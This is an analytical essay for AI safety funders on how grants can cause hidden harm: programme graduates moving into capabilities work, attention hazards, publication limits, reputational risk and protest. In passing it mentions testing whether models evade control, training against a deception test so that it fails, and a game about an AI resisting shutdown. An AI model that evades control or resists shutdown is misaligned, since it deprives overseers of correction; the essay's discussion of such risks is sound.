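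The survey is good evidence that programmes change careers but poor evidence about whether they do harm, because Bergal's team was looking for people doing promising work and was unlikely to hear from someone who had taken a safety course and then gone to build products. In an appendix, Bergal acknowledges that capacity-building can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential supporters, or empower people who make the field worse, such as Sam Bankman-Fried. She did not list sending people into capabilities work there, but commenters soon raised it.

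One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to build a community around extinction risk. The commenter thought capacity-building has probably been strongly net-negative so far if those companies count, but was unsure whether they should.

Oliver Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts costs that broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The same community has long worried publicly about AI, for altruistic reasons, and is one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about it. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the companies' acceleration of AI.

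Bergal agreed, and doubted that the companies had sped up AI enough to take away much time for useful improvements. She thought that without that acceleration, people would be facing the dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. She also expected future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones, because so much money and talent now enter AI for other reasons.

Habryka's rule prevents biased accounting, but it can't show whether the total is positive. That depends on how much the companies accelerated AI and what the world would have been like without a safety movement, and both sides were relying on intuition. Bergal's point about the future is more useful to someone considering a grant today, but it also reduces the expected benefits. The boom makes one more engineer matter less to the industry, but it also draws people into safety without a programme's help.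 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to that surge of interest, but maintains that the field would have grown far less without active recruitment.

### Habryka's rule of thumb

Habryka objected that capacity-building is too varied to judge as a whole. He thought some of it was predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad, with exceptions in both groups. When another commenter asked how to tell them apart, he said there was no one-sentence test but offered a rough guide. He was suspicious of programmes that mostly send people to places where "the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems" or towards becoming more powerful themselves. He thought better of programmes that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

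Under this test, a graduate's next employer matters much more than the graduate's intentions. A fellowship for journalists who cover AI would probably pass. One that mainly prepares engineers for AI companies would probably fail, even if every engineer meant to work on safety, because their salaries, promotions and colleagues' approval would all depend on a company that sells AI.

The part about personal power is harder to apply. A government official who regulates AI companies has more power than a blogger, and a programme that avoided powerful positions would leave them to people who know less about the dangers. Habryka said he was happy to register predictions about which classes of programme would turn out badly. A funder could ask him which of its current grantees belong to those classes, then check in five years where their graduates work.

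### Where MATS graduates work

MATS has published more about its graduates than most training programmes, but its figures come from different groups of people and use different categories.

| Source | Who it covers | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alumni survey | 72 people, a 46% response | 49% employed, 29% independent | 1.4% |
| Advertisement for the ninth programme | Alumni from before 2025, response rate not given | 80%, including security | Not given |
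| Comment by a member of MATS, 2026 | Employed alumni, response rate not given | Eight people... | ...for every one here |

The 2024 survey, which Richards summarized for MATS, covered alumni of the first four programmes. One respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni did not answer. If one in ten of those worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni surveyed would be about 6%.

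The alumni missing from the statistics may have differed from those included. *MATS alumni impact analysis* listed three people in capabilities work, two of whom had answered too late to be counted. Their jobs also show how hard this work is to classify. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety.

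The eight-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities jobs is the most recent figure and the lowest. The 2024 survey found about 35 people working in safety for each one in capabilities. MATS says the newer ratio comes from following careers over time, which would pick up people who changed jobs later, but it did not say in the comment how many alumni the ratio covered or how it classified them.

Jobs outside companies are even harder to count. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that more than 200 alumni work at places including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, but this total combines AI companies, a government body and nonprofits. It also reports that 10% of alumni from before 2025 co-founded active safety or security start-ups.

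The 2025 MATS alumni survey doesn't show how many graduates work on capabilities, because its published breakdown has no heading for that work. The breakdown covers 106 of the 123 respondents. Its percentages imply that about 101 were at a safety organization and about 86 at a leading AI company, so at least 81 appear under both headings. MATS also warns that the respondents lean towards successful alumni who are still engaged with the programme. If MATS sent the survey to all of the roughly 450 people it had trained by then, about 27% replied.

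Other programmes can avoid the problem of missing replies. The organizers of one AI safety course sent a survey and also looked up the public profiles of all 342 participants. They estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when the course accepted them and 123 by early 2024. The rise doesn't show how many would have started working on AI safety without the course.

### How MATS has answered its critics

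Ryan Kidd responded to the charge that MATS feeds capabilities research in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS advertised mainly to people worried about AI. It also made itself less attractive than an industry internship by paying less, asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and expecting them to know the material in an introductory course.

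Kidd added that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, so a few graduates going into capabilities work would not cancel the benefit. In the 2026 debate, a member of MATS raised the estimate to about 100, though they did not think 10 was unreasonable.

Kidd's argument concerns the typical capabilities researcher, and rests partly on the fact that many capabilities researchers work on things that hardly affect the danger. But a selective programme is meant to find unusually able people, and the charge about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic concerns a handful of founders. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a new track for founders, which could increase both the largest benefits and the largest harms.

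A participant in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes recalled having to take a safety course before the fourth but not the eighth. He believed most people in the eighth were very concerned about extinction risk, but he had met some who seemed never to have thought much about it. Habryka has complained that half the participants finish MATS unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

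For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure whether applicants wanted to work on safety for the right reasons. It asked them to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores made a mentor's shortlist, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The number of safety programmes an applicant had been involved with barely predicted whether they were shortlisted.

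For technical applicants to MATS, the score that decided who reached the final stage combined research skill, technical ability and "soft skills", with no separate component for motive. An ambitious applicant can learn which risks concern MATS without sharing that concern. An analysis of this score compared it only with mentors' choices, so it can't show whether high scorers stay in safety work. The analysis cites an internal memo in favour of stricter filtering.

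Giving motive more weight might not lower research quality much. In the same set of analyses, scores on a standard coding test strongly predicted who got into MATS in three programmes, but had no relation to how mentors later rated the people admitted. Nearly everyone admitted had probably scored well, which would make the test look less useful than it is, but MATS's analyst still recommended relying on it less.

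In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd also argued that if the field grows too fast, funders can raise their standards or, as a last resort, cut back grants. That would stop some newcomers, but it could also push trained people into company jobs. One Long-Term Future Fund manager thought his fund's shortage of money was having that effect. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing independent research, which often depends on small grants.

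### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Whether a programme has a good record depends partly on how a funder counts graduates who take safety jobs at AI companies. Linchuan Zhang favoured these jobs but mostly opposed other jobs at the same companies. People often justify those other jobs as experience for later safety work, but he thought machine learning jobs in online advertising or driverless cars would give almost as much experience. He also worried that working at an AI company would gradually distort a person's beliefs.

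Bergal seems to share his view of safety jobs, since she lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside METR and the UK AI Security Institute. One commenter in the debate disagreed. When someone suggested that recent recruits might struggle to get hired by AI companies, the commenter called this "a plus not a minus".

The argument against both kinds of job is that each makes the company stronger. A safety researcher can fix the faults that keep customers away. A respected safety team also makes the company look responsible, as early investors may have done for Anthropic, and this helps it recruit engineers and resist regulation. Zhang himself said a lot depends on whether the companies' safety work turns out to be "safety-washing".

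The reply is that some of the most important work can happen only inside a company, where staff can examine unreleased models and object before a launch, and that a company without a safety team would still build the models. This argument is persuasive for researchers who study deception or test whether a model will evade control, but much less so for someone whose "safety" job is to make a chatbot more reliable for customers. Zhang's distinction is therefore useful if the funder looks at what the person does each week rather than the team's name.

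### How many safety careers offset one in capabilities

The usual reason for giving safety researchers more weight is that there are so few of them. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. A commenter in the 2026 debate imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

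But lowering the ratio of capabilities to safety workers doesn't necessarily make the world safer. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would also lower it slightly, to 9.9:1. A funder has to compare the good that one graduate does with the harm that another does.

Suppose a programme has 80 graduates in safety and 10 in capabilities, the eight-to-one ratio that MATS reports, and the good done by one safety graduate counts as 1 unit. If safety is so neglected that a capabilities graduate does only 0.1 units of harm, one safety graduate offsets ten capabilities graduates. Suppose instead that the capabilities graduates join the team training the leading company's next model, while most safety graduates write papers that few people use, so each capabilities graduate does 10 units of harm. It then takes ten safety graduates to offset one capabilities graduate.

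| Harm from one capabilities graduate | Safety graduates needed to offset it | Total for all 90 graduates | Total if the programme changed 40 safety careers and 2 capabilities careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.1 | +79 | +39.8 |
| 10 units | 10 | −20 | +20 |

The last column leaves out people who would have done the same work anyway. Under the second weighting, this makes a harmful programme look beneficial, but it could also do the opposite. If the programme changed only 20 of the safety careers but eight of the capabilities careers, the total would be 20 − 80 = −60. The placement ratio is the same in each case, so a funder can't judge a programme from it alone.

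### What a funder can ask for

A funder can make several requests before renewing a grant:

- **Placement data for everyone.** The programme should look up graduates who don't reply and report them as unknown if it can't find them. It should separate safety jobs at AI companies, capabilities or product jobs there, jobs at nonprofits and in government, independent research, and work outside AI.
- **Follow-up after three and five years.** A first job says little about someone who later moves from a safety team to a product team. The funder should pay for this separately, because a small programme will otherwise spend the money on its next group of students.
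- **A comparison with people who just missed out.** MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026. If they end up in much the same jobs as the 120 or so who received offers, the fellowship probably changes few careers. With groups this small, a gap of five percentage points in capabilities jobs could easily be chance.
- **Selection for motive.** Applicants could explain in a live interview why AI might be dangerous and what would persuade them to leave a job at an AI company. Interviewers should record their ratings, so that the programme can later check whether the ratings predicted anything.

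A funder can also pay a graduate's salary at a nonprofit for a year after the training, which gives the graduate less reason to take the first company job on offer. One commenter in the 2026 debate made a related suggestion to insure people who leave secure jobs to start capacity-building projects. They would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they couldn't find other decent work. The commenter expected most of them to find a new job within months, so the guarantee would cost much less than its maximum.

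## Unwanted attention and damage to reputation

Courses, reports and campaigns bring people into AI safety by telling them how powerful AI could become, and some of those people may decide to build it instead. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of risk an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard involves only a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea or technology, even if everything about it is already public.

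Drawing attention to a dangerous technique can help people do harm even if the technique is already public, because it tells them where to look. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and must search for the effective ones. Suppose a hostile group has time to test 10 of 1,000 published techniques, and only one of the 1,000 would work. If the group picks at random, it has a 1% chance of finding that technique. If a safety report lists the 20 techniques that worry experts most, and the dangerous one is among them, picking from the list raises the chance to 50%. A funder therefore can't clear a project just by checking that its material is already public.

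Trying to hide the material can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Warnings that recruit builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

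Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI's founding is difficult to use as evidence. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) read it as Altman hitting back at a critic, and noted that other readers were confused about how to take it. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* and Alton's *The end is nigh* both repeat the claim, but they rely on Altman's word for it.

*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky initially wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, influenced Thiel's early AI investments, and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Thiel and Altman later discussed DeepMind's progress. Some of the people Yudkowsky recruited may therefore have responded to his early enthusiasm rather than his warnings. He also helped DeepMind's founders by introducing them to Thiel, but this was a personal favour rather than public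 attention.

Salon (2024) makes the broader accusation that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn about it. It includes people who founded or funded companies and people who wrote books or organized conferences, though only the books and conferences concern attention drawn to AGI.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* may be the best single example of attention causing harm. It brought the danger of advanced AI to a mass audience, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says it partly motivated OpenAI's founding. Three years before the book, Bostrom wrote that thinking about extinction risks might do more harm than good, although he hoped for the opposite.

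*AI 2027* is a more recent test. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced this scenario, relies on donors. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024), published before the scenario, praised the group's application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund more strongly than any other Mowshowitz had seen. He was impressed that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked what looked like most of his wealth to keep his right to speak.

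In the scenario, a company automates its own programming, then its AI research, and pulls ahead of its rivals. Some readers could take this as a business plan rather than a warning. But the scenario is very unlikely to have given companies the idea of automating coding, since Kokotajlo told an interviewer that he expected this to happen early partly because companies were already working hard on it.

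The effect of such warnings on governments is harder to judge. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's work. When his interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and he worried that China would not pause too. American politicians had already worried about Chinese AI for years, so his answer doesn't show that the scenario made him keener to compete.

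### What remains of the argument

The argument about general attention was much stronger when few people thought about advanced AI. Suppose that only 100 people were seriously trying to build AGI in 2010, and five more joined them because of an essay. That would have increased their number by 5%. If 100,000 people are working on it now and 50 more join because of a popular report, the increase is 0.05%.

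Much of today's attention to AI is also hostile. Transformer cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI (positive views minus negative ones) was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. A funder considering a documentary about AI risk therefore has little reason to fear that the film will alert the world to AI's power.

A report can still draw attention to particular methods that few people may be considering, such as an overlooked way of training models or the cheapest way of removing their safeguards. A funder should also consider whether a report would warn one government that its rival is about to take the lead. Bostrom described how a country that is already far ahead in military technology can end up worse off by rushing to build the next weapon, because its rivals soon copy it and both sides then have something more destructive.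 The same might happen with AI if a warning persuades the leading country to speed up.

### Limits on publication

A funder and a research team can agree before the grant begins who will see the results, and when. The most developed discussion of this concerns interpretability research. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* after people had noticed that designers of new kinds of language model were drawing on such research, as in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, described earlier. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* adds a second example, the "Hyena" paper, but its author doubted that either would bring advanced AI much closer.

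Hobbhahn and Chan started with the reasons to publish. Researchers can build on one another's work, newcomers can find it, and authors take more care when they know others will check their results. Academics also need publications for their careers. But a published method cannot be withdrawn, and most people who read a conference paper care more about making AI capable than making it safe. A company might also train its models against a published test for deception, and the test would then stop working.

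They recommended matching the audience to the risk. A team can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a specialist forum, put a paper online, or submit it to a conference, and each step usually reaches more readers. They thought that basic insights into how AI models work carried the most risk, methods for detecting something less, and further evidence for a known finding very little. They also warned that a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Publishing five minor results without causing harm is little evidence that a major sixth result will be safe to publish.

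The choice of venue does not guarantee a small audience. For example, one of Neel Nanda's projects spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. A funder worried about attention could let a team publish its paper but ask it not to promote the result.

Conjecture, the London safety company, went further and wrote a policy for its whole staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* sorts every project into one of three levels. Named individuals can know about a secret project, members of named groups about a private one, and anybody about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret. A private project can be published only if everyone working on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. When Conjecture released the policy, it was still asking outsiders to take on this job.

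As well as protecting secrets, the policy bars staff from revealing that Conjecture is using, or even interested in, a published technique for training AI faster, because this could draw attention to the technique and lead other people to try it.

Conjecture justified the small circles with some arithmetic. If each person independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is about 21% (0.95^30). For a group of five, the chance is about 77%.

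| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that five people all keep it | Chance that 30 people all keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Secrecy has drawbacks, some of which Conjecture acknowledged. It estimated that 99% of ideas are valuable only because they help other people think. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post wrote that software for looking inside models improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. One of them would accept capabilities being six months ahead of schedule in five years if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily by then. Another replied that any understanding good enough to make AI safe will also help people make it stronger, and that nobody can tell in advance whether an insight will do more for safety or for capabilities. This argument supports keeping a rare breakthrough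 private, but it doesn't give a funder a way to recognize one from a proposal.

Nanda thought that the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it. He argued that if publishing a project would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. This advice suits funders particularly well because they decide before the work is done. A funder who expects a project to need strict secrecy should first ask whether a safer one would teach researchers nearly as much.

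If the project is still worth funding, the agreement can limit who sees it:

- **Delayed publication.** The team waits six months, say, while safety researchers use the result, and must publish at the end unless the reviewers find a specific danger. Conjecture noted that people keep a secret more easily for one month than for ten years.
- **Prior review.** Two named outsiders read the draft within two weeks. They can ask the team to remove a method, but not a conclusion that embarrasses somebody.
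- **Private circulation.** The team keeps a list of everyone who has seen the work. The funder needs at least one qualified person on the list, because otherwise it can't judge whether to renew the grant.

These limits on publishing hurt junior researchers more than senior ones. A doctoral student who can't publish for a year may miss out on a job, so the funder should offer an extra year's salary or a second project that the student can publish.

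### Damage to an idea or a field

Conjecture's policy explicitly leaves out reputation. Funders should also treat it separately, because a true and harmless result can embarrass its funders, while a dangerous one can win a prize. Reputational harm can fall on a research idea, the field of AI safety, or the funder. A funder can avoid harm to itself by letting someone else pay, but the harm to the idea or the field is the same whoever pays.

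Weak work can harm an idea by driving able researchers away from it. Bostrom noticed that some topics attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them for fear of being taken for crackpots too. Most new work on the topic is then poor, which confirms the bad impression. Other researchers stay but protect their reputations by using needlessly elaborate mathematics or expensive equipment, which crackpots find hard to copy. The grantmakers who told 80,000 Hours that poor research had discredited a promising approach were probably describing something similar.

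In a famous example from the history of AI, newspapers reported in 1958 that the perceptron, an early neural network, would lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. It led to no such machines. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do some basic tasks, and most researchers and funders then neglected neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI models, for over a decade. Slow computers also held the field back, so nobody can say how much of the delay the exaggerated claims caused.

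A doubtful applicant is a bigger risk in a new area than in a crowded one, where readers can compare the work with something better. The funder could pay a second team to repeat the main experiment before anyone publicizes the results.

Advocacy harms the field when it creates opponents who then resist everything connected with AI safety. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. AI companies and investors campaigned hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Venture capitalists and AI executives have since backed Leading the Future, a political network that supports the industry. It has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

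The industry had so much money at stake that it would probably have organized against any serious regulation, so the bill's sponsors may not be to blame for this opposition. A funder who counted only the new opponents would also miss some gains. Newsom signed a milder AI safety law a year later, which he might not have done without the first fight. And 80,000 Hours lists the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among the successes that depended on philanthropy.

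A field can also suffer because of its best-known people. After Yudkowsky co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, New Statesman (2025) published a piece saying that he was not a serious person and that treating him as one was bad for everybody. Many people who first learn about AI safety from such a piece will never read a technical paper on it.

Political labels spread in the same way. AI safety has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A former Biden administration official said that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing senator, while many on the left in Washington think they are the devil. A grantee may inherit both reputations from a funder without ever having attended an effective altruism event.

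### When the funder is exposed

A funder may have good reason to refuse a project that ought to exist. Suppose a $200,000 project would do as much good as $400,000 of the funder's usual grants, for a net gain of $200,000. But it also has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that would lead donors to withdraw $20 million from the funder. The expected loss of $400,000 exceeds the gain, so this funder should refuse, but a private donor who doesn't face that risk should fund the project.

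In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas. *An update from Good Ventures* said that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grants and that the foundation no longer planned, by default, to enter new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy, which recommended most of the foundation's grants, apologized to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

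In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Oliver Habryka argued that what Open Philanthropy could fund changed because Moskovitz had become more worried about his public image around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said that a project then had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka had an interest in the matter. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, and Mowshowitz reported that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though Open Philanthropy's own staff thought it highly effective.

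Lightcone had also learned that funders can put grantees at risk, as well as the reverse. FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, sued Lightcone, which found it very hard to raise money until the two sides reached an expensive settlement. An applicant therefore has reason to ask about a funder's reputation and where its money comes from.

Good Ventures also told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right donor for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said the limits were fuzzy and might change, and that his organisation regularly recommended such groups to other donors. He thought good proposals were scarcer than funding, since millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for them.

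A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that people might not start right-of-centre groups if they expected the largest donor to refuse them. The grantmaker disputed the figure, especially for AI policy. If the critic was roughly right, the private donor in the example above may not exist, and turning down a grant to protect one donor's reputation can end a whole line of work. The refusals could also have partly caused the shortage of proposals.

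Legal and reputational risks contributed to the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026. The manager who announced it wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about had created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for them. These included grants to individuals, to businesses, and for work close to policy and advocacy. US charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates, so lawyers have to look closely at such work. Other grants created reputational risks for the charity or for effective altruism. Dealing with these risks took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager found himself considering only what the charity could easily handle.

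The fund's manager thought this policy was reasonable for the charity, but he did not want to work under it. He also had other reasons for closing the fund. More funders now support small AI safety projects, and he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable. The fund's successor can still make the unusual grants, and the charity is trying to make them easier. Fear of scandal affected which projects the manager was willing to consider, but it does not by itself explain why the fund closed.

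A funder that rejects a project only to protect its own reputation should tell the applicant so in writing. The applicant can then show the letter to another funder, who would otherwise have to guess whether the first had found a problem with the work.

### Protest and calls for a pause

PauseAI organizes protests to halt development of the most powerful AI. Members of Stop AI, a more radical group, have deliberately broken the law by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In March 2026, a separate protest, Stop the AI Race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's San Francisco office.

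The following month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the risk of human extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's greatest strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. He also expects a movement to drift towards whatever draws a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, and to drop extinction risk. This is plausible, because every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic put extinction risk last among its worries about AI.

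Advocates can also embarrass respectable organizations. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

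Defenders of protest reply that silence misleads people. If experts believe that AI will probably kill everyone but tell the public only that the matter deserves further study, voters will reasonably conclude that it isn't urgent. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign group, adds that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the laws contain. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about two years before the 2026 protest, a main complaint was that the field was too insular.

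The senior grantmaker who had discussed Good Ventures' limits partly agreed. He thought that people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the danger. But he also wrote that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working outside public view for years. He thought a funder needs both public argument and this less visible work, and should expect public argument to be a small part of the total.

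Transformer points out that decades of alarming messages about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, and argues that organized protest gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners usually describe harm that builds up over decades. Some AI campaigners say that everyone could die within a few years, which might affect an unstable person differently. A single attack isn't enough evidence to show whether such warnings lead to violence.

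Research on other movements gives funders some evidence about whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people became more supportive of a moderate group when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. Similarly, a British survey found that after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in 2022, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

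In earlier experiments, however, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement behind them. A radical group may therefore somewhat harm its own reputation while helping related groups.

None of this research was about AI, and its findings may not apply to AI groups. People can see that Friends of the Earth is moderate only if they know it is separate from Just Stop Oil. Most people could not tell PauseAI from Stop AI, or either from a research institute, so they may blame all of them for what one does.

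A funder could test this with an inexpensive survey. It could show half of a random sample a news report about a disruptive AI protest and the other half an unrelated report, then ask everyone what they think of a moderate group's proposals. The survey would need about 8,700 people to reliably detect a change of three percentage points, which would cost about $26,000 at $3 a person. The funder should also interview some politicians' staff, since politicians' reactions may matter more than the public's.

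Until someone does this, a funder can judge each group on its conduct. It can ask for a written rule against violence and threats, and find out who moderates the group's online forums and what they do when a member talks about hurting people. It can also ask how the group checks its factual claims. Refusing money to every group that protests would be too blunt, because it would treat a peaceful march like an attack.

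### Reputation or discomfort

Funders may also say "reputational risk" when they mean that they don't want to be seen with somebody. Mowshowitz noticed this as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He advised applicants to avoid associations that make people uncomfortable, because in practice recommenders asked themselves what "vibe" a group gave off and whether it was all right to be linked with it. A vague sentence about someone's competence could also badly damage an application. He thought this filter caught some bad actors but was not a robust justice system.

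A grantmaker who feels uneasy about an applicant may have noticed real signs of dishonesty without being able to name them, and the money may be gone by the time there is proof. But grantmakers also feel uneasy about applicants who are merely unfamiliar or who have annoyed someone influential. These applicants usually can't answer the complaint because they don't know what it is.

In AI policy, an applicant's manner sometimes affects how well they can do the job. In the 80,000 Hours guide, the author recalls often hearing that someone would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". This is a prediction about whether the project will work if the applicant is a lobbyist, but it is probably just a matter of taste if they will spend the grant writing software.

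A grantmaker can distinguish a risk to reputation from discomfort by writing down who would think worse of the funder, what those people would then do, and which other work would suffer. A colleague can check a reason like "Two senators would stop meeting our grantees", but not one like "People might find it weird". The grantmaker can also imagine making the grant anonymously. If they would then gladly fund it, the worry is about the funder's image, and another funder may be able to take over. If they would still refuse, the objection is about the applicant or the work, and the applicant should normally get a chance to answer it.

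## Why benefits are easier to see than harms

A funder will probably hear about a grant's benefits, because the grantee wants another grant. But if the grant helps an AI company build a dangerous system sooner, the funder may never find out. Funders usually do hear about damage to their own reputation, from donors or journalists.

Suppose a team receives $200,000 to build a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning. A year later, the team reports that two safety groups use the tool and that a conference has accepted a paper about it. Three AI companies have also used the tool to train better models, and each has saved about a month. The companies treat their use of the tool as a trade secret, so neither the team nor the funder knows about it.

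Even someone who knew about the companies would struggle to describe the harm. Faster progress has no particular victim, because it slightly raises the risk for everybody. The harm also has no date, since a funder can look up when a paper came out but not when dangerous AI would have arrived without the grant. By contrast, an employee bullied by a grantee can complain to the funder the same week.

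This may be partly why Linchuan Zhang's warnings about applications to the Long-Term Future Fund were about people's conduct, and possibly never about capabilities. His own explanation was that his colleagues were already sensible about capabilities, where the private information he could add seldom helps.

Almost nobody has the job of looking for hidden harm. *Review of past grants*, an online discussion, began with a complaint about $100,000 that the fund had given a company for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. The company had produced very little. The manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in hindsight, but said most early projects of this kind come to nothing. Grantees sent the fund a progress report every six months, and a manager said better public reviews of past grants would be a top priority if there were more time.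 An outsider can spot wasted money by looking for the game, but has no such easy way to check whether a grant sped up AI.

Benefits can be hard to trace too. In the same discussion, people argued about *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but one commenter knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it. Another soon replied that they knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game. A third had played it months before reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought it had made the book's ideas easier to grasp. People like to say that something drew them towards AI safety, but someone whom the game inspired to build more powerful AI would be less likely to read the discussion, and even less likely to mention it there.

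### The missing list of harmful grants

In 2023, Zhang admitted that he could not name the fund's ten worst grants or estimate how bad they had been, but said the fund was working on it. The fund does not seem to have published such a list before it closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why the managers are leaving and where the remaining money will go, but does not review grants that did harm. No other AI safety funder seems to have published such a review either, although some may have done one privately.

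When Asya Bergal stepped down as the fund's chair in 2023, she said openly that replies were slow, managers were overworked and grants got too little discussion. She named seven grants she considered great, including one to MATS, but none she thought had done harm. She explained that her criticisms were mostly about how the fund treated applicants because she had no particular reason to think its choice of grants had got worse. She may have been right, but a fund that doesn't look for harm is unlikely to find evidence that its choices have got worse.

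The closest thing to a review came from an outside researcher, Nuño Sempere, who in 2021 searched the internet for the results of grants the fund had made in two rounds, in 2018 and 2019.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
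| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere had no category for harm, so the worst rating was "not successful". He judged each grant mainly by whether it had achieved its stated purpose. A project that did what it promised and also sped up AI could therefore have received the highest rating. He found the results a little disappointing, while one commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. Both treated a failed grant as if it had lost only money.

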